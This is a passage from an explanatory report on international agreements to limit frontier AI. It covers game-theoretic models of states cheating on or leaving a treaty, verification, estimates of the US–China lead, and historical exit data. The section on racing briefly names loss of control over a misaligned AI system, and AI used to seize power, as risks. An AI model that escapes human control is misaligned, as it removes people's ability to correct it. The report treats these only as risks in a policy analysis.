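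The players also believed the experimenter about the odds, but with a new technology, experts may disagree about the range itself. It is unclear how much worse that would be. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that some studies find groups do better when they know the probabilities, while others find no significant difference.

### AI has no agreed danger point

No government can say how much compute a dangerous AI system would need, and any limit agreed today would have to be lowered as training data and algorithms improved. A treaty could instead restrict capabilities, such as the ability to replicate without human help or to carry out advanced cyberattacks. That would address the danger more directly, but Finke says nobody has yet defined capability levels in a way that would withstand developers' attempts to get around them.

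The same difficulty affects the decision to loosen a cap. Finke wants the condition for doing so to be accurate, meaning that it captures whether the risk has really fallen, and verifiable, meaning that members can tell without dispute whether they have met it. In general, more of one means less of the other:

- A fixed end date is easy to verify, but the risk may be no lower when the date arrives.
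- Progress in safety research and in society's readiness is a more accurate guide, but members could argue about how much is enough.
- A period without serious AI incidents is fairly easy to check. However, a member that wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident, and a quiet period under the cap does not show that lifting it would be safe.

Finke puts accuracy ahead of verifiability, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Barrett's theory is a reason to give verifiability more weight, since states restrain themselves without enforcement only when everyone can see where the limit is. But crossing a visible limit isn't necessarily catastrophic. A training run 1% over the cap might cause no harm, so the other members would still have to punish the breach themselves. Barrett advises looking for measures that don't depend on a threshold, such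 as the trade restrictions that helped the Montreal Protocol protect the ozone layer.

In this theory, AI has one advantage over climate change. An uncertain threshold does less damage when few countries are involved, the possible loss is enormous and the range is narrow. Frontier AI roughly meets the first condition, and it meets the second if extinction is a real possibility. But in Barrett's model, all countries agree on the loss and the odds, and the United States and China may not.

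### Could a crisis change governments' minds?

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, argue that rapid progress may be possible only after an AI crisis. They see little chance of a binding agreement under present conditions because, in their view, the United States has no incentive to constrain its own industry by treaty and China cannot accept outside inspection of its models. A financial collapse, a disaster with autonomous weapons or the loss of control over an AI system could make the danger of doing nothing too great to ignore. Governments would then make decisions faster, and those that normally block agreements would find it harder to do so.

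The paper's main precedents are the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, the 2007–08 financial crisis and WannaCry, a 2017 cyberattack that infected more than 200,000 computers in a day. It argues that a crisis should help most when the harm is undeniable and falls on all the major powers, and when trusted experts and working institutions already exist. COVID-19 met few of these conditions, and the paper concludes that it left little or no lasting international machinery.

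In terms of Barrett's model, a crisis would mainly raise governments' estimate of the loss. It would narrow the uncertain range only if investigators could work out how close other systems were to the same failure. None of the three earlier crises that serve as the main precedents led governments to accept binding rules with penalties for states that broke them.

Chernobyl is the closest example. Within five months of the accident, according to Flakus and Johnson, states had adopted two conventions, one on giving notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping countries that suffer them. A collection from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) also covers later changes to the civil liability treaties, which concern compensation for damage. Rules for running reactors safely took much longer. The Convention on Nuclear Safety was adopted in June 1994, eight years after the accident, and entered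 into force in October 1996 (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Convention on Nuclear Safety*).

The convention binds its members to high safety standards but contains no verification provisions, as the security organisation NTI notes. Members report on their own performance and comment on each other's. *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015) says that the convention cannot compel states to meet their obligations. Japan reported in 2010, a year before the Fukushima disaster, that it had implemented the convention, but Hibbs concludes that it had not met the standards on independent regulation and plant siting.

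After Fukushima, governments had a second chance to add stronger rules, with the institutions already in place. Russia and Switzerland proposed making international safety standards and reviews compulsory, but China, India and the United States refused. Switzerland then proposed a narrower amendment. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Summary Report* (2015), the amendment would have required countries to design new plants to avoid long-term contamination outside the site, and to apply the same aim when improving old ones. Countries with older reactors feared that they would have to close them.

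At a one-day conference in February 2015, the members failed to agree on the amendment and adopted a political declaration instead. According to Hibbs, opponents of compulsory standards had argued that some nuclear countries would not take part in a binding agreement on those terms. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear inspectorate (ENSI), called the result a success in an ENSI statement, but Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* quotes him as saying that the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide had not been achieved.

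The financial crisis led to more demanding rules, but mostly through national law. Governments created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate oversight, and regulators agreed on Basel III, a set of standards for how much capital banks must hold. Wilkinson and colleagues report that most major financial centres follow these standards. Basel III is not a treaty, and no international body can fine a state for failing to adopt it. National regulators can penalise banks that break the rules they have adopted.

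WannaCry is the weakest precedent. Wilkinson and colleagues credit it with improving Britain's response to cyberattacks and clarifying which targets states consider off limits, but they concede that it produced little international governance. States had already begun developing the relevant UN norms by 2015, two years before the attack.

The speed of the response after Chernobyl depended on what governments were asked to do. Every country wants to hear about a neighbour's accident, and promising to report its own is a small concession. Safety standards are harder to accept because they can force a country to close reactors. After an AI crisis, governments would therefore probably agree on incident reporting and emergency contacts well before they agreed on strict limits on training. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties in advance, and point out that the United States had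 a draft amendment on refrigerant gases ready years before countries agreed to the Kigali Amendment in 2016. A draft would save time, but it would not make an indispensable member accept penalties. A crisis could also make agreement harder if governments saw how powerful the technology was and one of them decided it had to get the technology first.

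## Why would a state break or leave an agreement to limit AI?

A government bound by an AI limit always has another option, which is to develop the technology faster than the other members expect. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, treat this as a gamble. Breaking the limit improves a state's chance of winning a race for dominant AI, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would harm every state. Put simply, a state gains by defecting if:

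added chance of winning × value of winning > added chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe

Suppose, as an illustration, that a secret training programme would raise a government's chance of winning by 10 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by five. The government would gain by defecting unless it considers catastrophe at least twice as bad as winning is good. If it believes the programme adds only one point of risk, that threshold rises to ten times.

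Suppose two governments both count catastrophe five times as heavily as victory. One believes the risk is five points, so it weighs a gain of 10 against a loss of 25 and keeps the agreement. The other believes the risk is one point, so it weighs a gain of 10 against a loss of 5 and cheats. Disagreement about risk can therefore break a coalition whose members share the same values. Persuading the second government to comply would require evidence that catastrophe is more likely than it thinks, because it already agrees about how bad one would be.

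### How big an advantage would a cheat need?

Aarne and Petrie also give a formal model with two rival states or blocs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, while losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Once one state discovers that the other is cheating, it drops its own limits and an open race begins. Neither state gains by cheating if:

W × (1 − r) × p < 1

Here W is the value of winning, r is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and p is the probability that the first state to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. With W at 1.5 and r at 10%, the values that Aarne and Petrie use, cheating is worthwhile only if p is above 74%. The same formula gives the other thresholds in this table.

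| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Winning worth 1.5 | Winning worth 2 | Winning worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 51% | 34% |
| 10% | 74% | 56% | 37% |
| 30% | 95% | 71% | 48% |

If the two states are equally advanced and each notices cheating immediately, the first to cheat has about a 50% chance of winning the race. Where the threshold is below 50%, as it is throughout the last column, a state would rather race than keep the agreement, even without a head start.

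Whether an agreement is stable depends a lot on how much governments want to win. Aarne and Petrie set the value of winning at 1.5 as a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would put it between 2 and 10, and one that mostly wanted to keep what it had would put it near 1. Their 10% risk figure draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Nobody knows which figures Washington or Beijing would use, so the model can show that a stable agreement is possible but not that one is likely.

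The model also treats losing to a rival as no better than extinction, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If losing were worth half as much as the agreement, the 74% threshold would fall to 61%.

A state that is already ahead has less reason to sign. If it expects an 80% chance of winning and values victory 1.5 times as much as the agreement, it will join only if it thinks a race carries at least a 17% risk of catastrophe. If it puts the risk at 10%, the other side would have to offer concessions that made the agreement about 8% more valuable to it before it would join.

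### Verification shortens a cheat's lead but can expose secrets

Inspectors can make this agreement more stable without physically stopping anyone. If they detect a breach quickly, the other side can respond before the cheating state gets far ahead, which keeps p close to 50%. This benefit is separate from the one in repeated games, where better detection makes punishment more likely.

Quick detection also makes suspicion less dangerous. A state that would prefer to keep the agreement may still break it because it fears its rival is about to. Suppose W is 1.5, r is 10%, and the two rivals have even odds of winning if they cheat at the same time. If the first to cheat alone would have a 70% chance of winning, a state does better by cheating when it believes the chance that its rival is cheating is above about 17%. If faster detection cuts the first mover's chance of winning to 55%, that threshold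 rises to about 79%.

That tolerance would be useful, because the evidence will often be ambiguous. A member might refuse one inspection for innocent reasons, or do a little private research into ways round the rules. Aarne and Petrie point out that finding one secret data centre would also make people wonder how many others there were. A member that was caught could try to win back trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections.

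But inspections also create risks for honest members. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that many forms of verification could unintentionally reveal sensitive information. An inspector checking that a training run was legal might learn how the developer trained the model. The state with the best methods has the most to lose from this, and it may also worry that a detailed map of its data centres would help a rival sabotage them. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to confirm compliance while revealing as little else as possible.

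### How long is the American lead?

The chance of winning by cheating also depends on where each state starts. The most recent estimate, from 27 November 2026, is by Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Other estimates from late 2026 are a little lower:

- ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months between public releases. Its author would add about two months because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for longer.
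- 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months.
- Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports a range of three to six months.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of around 3%, the lowest on record. The figure comes from a state newspaper and measures the gap in performance, not in time.

These estimates suggest that if the United States stopped advancing and China secretly continued at its present pace, China would catch up in well under a year. But China probably couldn't keep up that pace, because some of its progress comes from following American companies. Chinese developers use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and they can buy specialised training data more cheaply a few months after American companies have used it. ChinaTalk estimates that without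 such help China would be 13 to 14 months behind. That estimate starts from the fact that the top American developers have 16 times more compute, and there is little evidence on how much distillation helps.

For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the important question is how far behind China would be if the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would probably keep its lead if it slowed down, and that it could regulate its own industry without a deal with China. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* still calls for reciprocal Chinese restraint. If ChinaTalk is right, a treaty is less risky for the United States but also less necessary. China has a different problem, because a limit that froze both countries' models at their current level would keep it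 in second place.

Better estimates of a country's lead may not settle whether it will slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for the United States to slow down, and getting no clear answer. Qian argues that perceived threats influence the decision more than benchmarks do. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has put the US lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts". A government that thinks this way would find it hard to accept even a short period in which a rival might be cheating.

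### When a stronger rival cannot bind itself

Members also have to think about what a rival will do once it is stronger. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states fight when both would do better with a deal. One of his answers is a commitment problem, in which a state that is gaining power cannot credibly promise not to demand more later. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argued that large and rapid shifts in power cause deals to break down in this way.

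Suppose two states share the benefits of AI under a treaty, and each gets 50 a year. State A expects that a breakthrough in a year will let state B dictate terms and leave A with 10 a year. If A starts a race now, it expects 35 a year, because competition wastes some of the benefits.

Over ten years, A would get 500 if the treaty lasted and 350 if it raced now. If A waits and B takes advantage of the breakthrough, A gets only 140. B could offer A the whole 100 in the first year, but that would raise A's total only to 190, still less than A would get from racing. B can promise to keep sharing equally, and may mean it, but A can't enforce the promise. If the breakthrough would leave A with 30 a year instead of 10, the same first-year payment would bring A's total to 370, and the treaty could survive.

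Aarne and Petrie apply this reasoning to states that are militarily strong but falling behind in AI, which may feel pressure to use their military advantage while they still have it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI for the same reason. Aarne and Petrie expect lagging states to insist early on a guarantee that preserves the balance of power. Leading states would much prefer to promise only that they won't threaten anyone's sovereignty. But by the time an unforeseen technology tested that promise, the other states might be too weak to enforce it.

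A treaty that slows AI development also slows these shifts, which makes promises easier to believe. But a cap on training compute would leave members free to improve their algorithms or build up their chip industries. One member could gain a dangerous lead without breaking any rule, and a rival that saw this coming might withdraw legally while it still had a chance to catch up.

### Progress outside the coalition

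States outside a treaty could start from open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, run and modify. By Epoch AI's measure, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. These states would still need chips to run the models on a large scale or improve on them.

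AI progress outside the treaty makes it less valuable to its members. In Aarne and Petrie's example, if outsiders still posed a 5% risk of catastrophe while both members complied, the threshold for cheating would fall from 74% to about 70%. The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that members could secretly move research to countries where nobody inspects it. Monitoring non-members is also expensive, especially for small states with little intelligence infrastructure, and the burden is heaviest at the start, when the coalition has few members to share it.

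Researchers may move too. The MIRI team argues that so few people can advance frontier AI that even a handful of departures would matter. There is little sign of an exodus so far. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to research cited by Qian. Qian attributes this partly to pay, which is about eight times higher at American labs, and partly to plentiful compute and the chance to work at the frontier. A treaty that capped American training runs would weaken the last two attractions, so past behaviour may be a poor guide. The MIRI team proposes offering former AI developers funded jobs in safer research, which would also make them more expensive for other countries to hire.

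### Pressure from firms and voters

The MIRI team predicts that firms will lobby against a treaty that binds only them. Companies have already cited foreign competition to argue against rules at home. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of OpenAI, which argued that restrictions on training with copyrighted material would damage America's prospects against China.

Firms will accept some costs when a measure also holds back their competitors. The Hindustan Times article reports that Anthropic might give up 5–7% of its revenue by trying to stop distillation. Industry would therefore probably resist a treaty less if foreign competitors had to follow the same rules. The MIRI team suggests banning imports of AI services from competitors that don't follow them.

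Elections can change a state's position even when the technology hasn't changed. In the first illustration, a government that believed in the five-point risk kept the agreement, but a successor that believed in the one-point risk would break it. If each of three American presidential elections had a 20% chance of producing a government that preferred to leave, the United States would have only about an even chance of still being a member after 12 years. The 20% is invented, but any treaty meant to last for decades will have to survive leaders who didn't negotiate it and may not share the fears behind it.

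### Is racing in a state's interest?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that winning a race to build AGI is much less desirable than it looks, and that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. By AGI they mean AI that can act autonomously and is at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work.

They begin with the strategic situation as supporters of racing see it, then revise the payoffs in three steps. The table shows one state's payoffs at each step. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

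| | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner will dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. He thinks the survival of the free world depends on who gets it first.

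Humans might lose control of a misaligned AI system, meaning one that doesn't act as its developers intend. Even if developers solved that problem, a small group could use an obedient system to seize power, rivals could start a preventive war, and societies could gradually hand over control to AI or break down under repeated disruption. Racing to build AI also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

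The second revision is that the prize, world domination, might require a very large lead, because rivals only slightly behind could still defend themselves, steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) also expects AI breakthroughs to spread rapidly to America's rivals, but it concludes that Washington should use the short window before they spread to build a lasting advantage.

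These two revisions do not make restraint the better choice. In the third row, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A self-interested state has a reason for restraint only in the last row, which depends on cooperation working. Even then, racing is the better response to a rival that races, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no state can be certain that a rival such as China or the United States will race whatever others do, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain. In 2025 they did not think a race had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were open-weight. Some of this has changed, as American developers now try hard to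 stop Chinese firms from learning from their models, although most Chinese companies still publish their best models.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention a stronger answer but leave it out of their payoffs. If extinction would be far worse than domination by a rival, and a second racer would make extinction much more likely, a state should hold back even when its rival doesn't. Supporters of racing can reply that the rival's project would create most of the danger by itself, so joining in adds little risk and might prevent defeat. Which side is right depends on how much danger the second racer adds, and there is no reliable estimate of that.

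## How often do states leave, and what happens to those who stay?

Governments rarely leave demanding agreements, even though they have plenty of reasons to. Most international organisations survive a departure, and about half the states that leave one later return. But most of these organisations deal with subjects such as trade, health or culture, and very few have tried to hold back a technology that could determine which state is strongest.

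### How rare exits are

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 488 exits across 534 formal international organisations between 1914 and 2022. Of these, 387 were withdrawals and 101 were suspensions, in which the members removed a state for breaking the rules, often after a coup or a badly flawed election. Each organisation has at least three member states, a founding treaty and a permanent secretariat. No central register records exits, so von Borzyskowski and Vabulas compiled their own list from a news database, the organisations' archives and other sources.

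States have withdrawn from international organisations three or four times a year on average. According to Good Authority, only 90 of 534 organisations have ever had a member withdraw, and the rate of withdrawal has not risen over the past 10 to 15 years.

Exits are also uncommon in two other counts. *International Organizations in Turbulent Times*, by Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi, counts exits from regional bodies such as the European Union. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* uses the United Nations' treaty registry to count unilateral exits, in which one state leaves a treaty that still binds the others.

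| What states left | Period | Number of exits |
|---|---|---|
| 534 formal organisations | 1914–2022 | 387 |
| 73 regional organisations | 1945–2022 | More than 50 |
| 2,579 treaties among several states | 1945–2010 | 572 |

Over the period that Schmidt studied, states ratified these treaties 74,255 times, and there was about one unilateral exit for every 130 ratifications. The registry does not record when a state stops complying without formally leaving, so we cannot infer from a low exit rate how many members cheat.

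On 7 January 2026, President Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the United Nations. Only six of the 66 are formal organisations in the sense used above. A few, such as the United Nations University, have no member states, so the United States has no membership to give up. The list also omits the organisations where the United States has most power, including NATO, the World Bank and the United Nations itself. Leaving six formal organisations would still be a record, as the United States had previously left 18 in total and never more than two in a year.

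### Most threats come to nothing

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that, by some calculations, states do not carry out about 90% of their threats to withdraw. Many threats are bargaining moves. In 2018, for example, the Trump administration said it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver one another's mail. The administration won lower costs for the United States, particularly in comparison with China, and took back its notice before the waiting period ended.

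States seem more likely to carry out threats to leave regional organisations. Panke and colleagues count more than 120 threats and more than 50 exits. If every exit followed a threat, states carried out roughly four in ten threats. The true share is lower if some states left without warning. The two research teams may also count threats differently, since a threat that a president repeats in ten speeches could be counted once or ten times.

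If a member of an AI treaty threatens to leave, the other members could reasonably start by assuming that the chance it will do so is between one in ten and four in ten. But they should not assume that a member that has made no threat will stay. If each of the 387 withdrawals had followed a separate threat, and states carried out only a tenth of their threats, there would have been almost 4,000 threats. It is more likely that many governments left without making a threat that anyone recorded.

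### Which states leave

Two-thirds of withdrawals happen because the state wants something changed, according to Good Authority. As the first section explained, states are more likely to leave when their aims have moved away from those of the other members, or when they are losing power. A declining state expects to have less influence later, so it has a reason to demand changes now, while a rising state can get better terms by waiting. In an AI treaty, a member with a shrinking lead would therefore be more likely to leave than one that was catching up.

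Contrary to popular explanations, closer ties to the world economy do not make a country more likely to leave, and the first section ruled out populism as well. More surprisingly, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that states are no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement than other organisations.

Adding penalties to an AI treaty could drive members out, even if strict organisations lose no more members than lenient ones. States choose which organisations to join, and those that expect to break the rules tend to avoid the strict ones. Suppose a strict organisation invites ten states, four of which would leave after the first penalty. Those four never join, and the other six join and stay. A lenient organisation might admit all ten and also lose none. The two organisations would have the same exit rate, even though adding the same penalties to the lenient one would drive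 out four members.

Researchers also disagree about whether organisations with greater authority see more withdrawals. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild found that they do, while Dijkstra and Ghassim found no relationship.

Organisations that become stricter after states have joined are a better test. The International Whaling Commission did so in 1982, when its members agreed to a moratorium on commercial whaling. Canada left that year, and Iceland left in 1992 but returned ten years later. Japan spent years trying to have the ban lifted, then announced in 2018 that it would leave. The commission survived, and its remaining members agree with each other more, but the ban no longer binds Japan, one of the countries whose whaling it was meant to stop.

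The same could easily happen with an AI limit. Members would have to keep lowering a cap on training compute, and a state that accepted a loose cap in the first year might refuse a tighter one in the fifth.

### Does one exit lead to others?

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas have given answers that seem to conflict on whether one state's exit prompts others. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), they summarise their earlier work as showing that contagion is one of the main drivers of withdrawal. In their 2026 brief, they say that one exit does not usually prompt others, but is more likely to when the departing state is economically or politically powerful.

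Both statements can be true, because one exit can make others much more likely and still leave them unlikely. Suppose each member of a 50-state organisation normally has a 0.2% chance of leaving in any year, and a major power's exit triples that chance for the other 49. The probability that at least one of them leaves within a year rises from about 9% to about 25%, which still leaves about a 75% chance that none does.

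A treaty may be more prone to further exits once one state has left. In Schmidt's data, only 222 of the 572 unilateral exits were the first from the treaty concerned, so about 60% were from treaties that another state had already left. That doesn't prove that states copied each other, because the exits may have been decades apart or several states may have had the same complaint.

Departures from the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which promotes industry in developing countries, show how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Britain left in 2012, and eight more countries had followed by 2017: Lithuania (also in 2012), New Zealand (2013), Belgium, Denmark, France, Greece and Portugal (between 2014 and 2016), and finally Slovakia.

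Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call this a virtual domino effect, but they accept that a shared grievance can also cause a series of exits.

UNIDO had already survived a bigger loss. In 1995 the United States announced that it would leave, which cost the organisation a quarter of its budget. UNIDO cut staff and restructured. Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised substantial extra money. This account relies partly on UNIDO's own annual reports, and UNIDO had every reason to present the reforms as a success. Still, it suggests that other members wait to see what happens to an organisation before deciding whether to follow a major power out.

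The remaining members also watch what happens to the state that left. Britain's difficult exit from the European Union after its 2016 vote to leave increased support for the union in other member states, although many observers had feared that more states would leave.

States have often left international organisations in groups, for reasons that had little to do with the organisations themselves. Between 1935 and 1940, the Axis powers and several other European and Latin American countries left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization. Between 1949 and 1952, the Soviet Union and its neighbours left global bodies and formed their own. Similarly, a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan, could end cooperation between the United States and China under an AI treaty, even if the treaty worked well.

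### Do organisations survive the loss of a member?

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested whether organisations were more likely to die in the year after a member announced its withdrawal. They followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014 and counted one as dead if it fell below three members, closed its secretariat or went ten years without a full meeting. By that definition, 136 died. The test allowed for differences in the organisations' size, region and purpose, and for the two world wars.

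On average, a withdrawal made no significant difference to whether an organisation survived, and neither did several members leaving at once. But organisations were more likely to die after a founding member announced its exit, and less likely to die after an economically powerful member did. Members counted as powerful if their economies were in the world's top fifth or among the three largest in the organisation.

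The United States and China would probably be both founders and powerful members of an AI treaty, so these results give no clear prediction for the two states that matter most. Each result also has weaknesses.

The estimate implies that an organization is about five times as likely to dissolve in the year after a founder leaves, but the margin of error runs from about 1.4 times to 20 times. The exit may also be a symptom of decline rather than a cause. For example, founding members left the Warsaw Pact before it dissolved, but the end of the Cold War explains both events.

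The estimate for exits by powerful states implies that the organisations they leave have almost no risk of dying. An estimate this extreme usually means that no organisation in the sample died in the year after such an exit, which is weak evidence that the exit helped. Of the 51 organisations that powerful states left, five eventually died.

Both results also lose statistical significance if the analysis uses the date the withdrawal took effect instead of the date it was announced. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the prospect of losing money and support causes the harm, and that members may have adapted by the time the state leaves.

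### When states come back

Estimates of how many departing states later return range from 40% in the 2024 article to just over half in the 2026 brief. Organisations were more likely to survive if the state came back, but that may only be because a state cannot rejoin an organisation that no longer exists.

The United States has twice left and rejoined UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency. It announced its first exit in 1983 and returned in 2003, after reforms to the agency's budget and hiring. It left again in 2018 and returned in 2023, partly to keep China from gaining influence in its absence. Its third withdrawal is due to take effect on 31 December 2026.

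Of the 12 organisations that the United States announced it was leaving between 1919 and 2011, it rejoined six. The quickest return, to the International Labour Organization in 1980, took three years, and the slowest, to a body for marine research, took more than 50. Returns this slow would come too late for an AI treaty. Chinese AI models are only months behind American ones, so a member that left for even three years could change the balance of power before it came back.

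### What the remaining members can do

Losing a member that disagrees with all the others can make it easier for the rest to act. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) studied how regional organisations changed after exits and threats of exit, and found that members often strengthened the institution. These were exploratory case studies, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see a recent example in the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted it on 20 May 2025, after the United States announced that it was leaving the organisation. According to WHO, the agreement is legally binding. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas doubt that such a broad treaty would have been possible with the United States taking part.

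Eighteen months later, however, the agreement was still incomplete because it lacked an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and on distributing the vaccines and treatments that come from them. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported in July 2026 that developed countries wanted users to have anonymous access to the sequences. Developing countries would then have to hand over their data with no guarantee of receiving the resulting medicines.

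WHO has described the annex as a critical step towards letting countries consider signing and ratifying the agreement. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published on 13 November, gives May 2027 as the new target.

The American exit may have made the main text easier to agree on, but it did not settle the dispute between the rich and poor countries that stayed. An AI coalition without the United States could have similar trouble if countries that host data centres disagreed with countries that only use AI about who should have access to the permitted models.

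### What leaving costs

If nobody can force a major power to comply, damage to its reputation may be the main thing that holds it back. Schmidt estimates the size of that damage by comparing the members a departing state leaves behind with similar states outside the treaty. The study counts how many of the departing state's existing treaties each group ratified.

Over the seven years after an exit, ratifications by the remaining members fell by 7.9% relative to those by states outside the treaty, whose behaviour did not change. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means about 29 fewer ratifications out of 368. Exits from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects, but only nine of the 222 first exits were from security treaties.

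*The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2025) finds that withdrawal is associated with worse political risk ratings and lower investor confidence. It also reduces a state's chance of winning an elected seat on the UN Security Council, though this cannot deter the United States or China, which have permanent seats. States that left economic organisations suffered only limited material losses on average, partly because governments mostly leave organisations they can do without. The average loss therefore understates what a state would lose by leaving an organisation it depended on.

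These consequences could make a government hesitate to leave an organisation over a budget dispute, but they would do little to stop one that expected to win a race for dominant AI. An AI coalition would need to make the consequences of leaving much more severe than they have usually been, or reduce what a member could gain by leaving.

### Can a president win votes by leaving?

Withdrawal may also do little political damage at home, at least with some voters. *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) reports four survey experiments conducted in the United States in 2018 and 2020.

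Two of the surveys, held just before the 2020 US election, asked people to choose between invented presidential candidates with randomly assigned policies and backgrounds. Even when told that some international organisations fall short, 65% of respondents preferred to remain in them and 35% to withdraw. The main analysis covered the 1,824 people who passed attention checks. Candidates who supported withdrawal gained about five percentage points among Republicans but lost six to ten points among Democrats and four or five among independents.

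The other two experiments tested whether a politician could change people's minds. In 2018, 862 people read about an economic organisation that had disappointed the United States. Some also read one sentence saying the organisation had harmed national security, worsened the effects of globalisation or cost too much. Among the 479 who passed the attention checks, support for leaving was 12% for those who hadn't read such a sentence and 25% for those who had.

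A second test, in 2020, described a president who had taken the country out of NATO, the World Trade Organization and the World Meteorological Organization. It had 2,826 participants, and the analysis covered 1,854 of them. Telling participants that these bodies did not serve the national interest raised support for withdrawal by about 6%, and independents accounted for most of the change.

This second experiment also gave some people a deliberately weak reason, that the organisations' headquarters needed to move. The national-interest argument did significantly better than this one on only one of four measures, which was how much people thought the president had achieved for them personally. So voters may respond to any reason at all, not specifically to an appeal to the national interest.

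Public opinion doesn't determine policy. Although the parties' voters differ in their opinions, Democratic administrations withdrew from seven organisations between 1945 and 2022 and Republican ones from six. Arias and Bassan-Nygate, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, expect American withdrawals to weaken Republican support for particular kinds of cooperation without undermining public support for global governance in general.

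The experiments did not cover a treaty that restricts a technology. A president who wanted to leave an AI treaty could say that it held back American companies while China cheated, and voters might find that more persuasive than a complaint about a meteorological organisation. Supporters could point to the danger of catastrophe, which none of the organisations in the experiments was meant to prevent.

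### The closest cases to a limit on AI

The research on organisations leaves out most of the arms treaties discussed later, and it sets a low standard for survival. If the United States and China left an AI treaty and a few dozen other states kept meeting, the organisation would count as surviving even though no frontier developer was under any limit.

Commodity organisations are a closer comparison to AI treaties because their price and supply quotas worked only if each member restrained itself. Three of the five organisations that ceased to exist after a powerful state left dealt with commodities.

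One of them was the International Bauxite Association, whose members produced the ore used to make aluminium. Australia, which mined 30% of the world's supply, announced in 1991 that it was leaving. The association never recovered from losing key members and the resulting shortage of money, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas date its end to 1997.

The International Tin Council also faced pressure from outside, as new technology had reduced demand for tin and non-member producers were selling too much of it. When its treaty expired in 1982, two founding members, the United States and Brazil, did not sign the next one. By 1985 the council could no longer stop the price from falling, and it ended in 1990. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that none of the 12 organisations the United States left between 1919 and 2011 ceased to exist, but their list of American withdrawals includes the Tin Council.

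A limit on frontier AI would face the same two pressures, from progress in technology and from states that had never joined. But outsiders would find it harder to undercut an AI coalition than the tin council, because very few firms can make the chips that frontier AI needs, whereas other producers could supply tin when the council's members held back. This will hold as long as chipmaking remains limited to a few firms and the states where they are based stay in the coalition.

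## Why are enforcement provisions given up to keep members in?

A penalty for breaking a treaty matters most to the states that expect to break it. A government that is sure of meeting its obligations can accept a harsh penalty, but one with doubts has a reason to demand a milder penalty as a condition of joining. If the other states cannot do without that government, it will often get its way.

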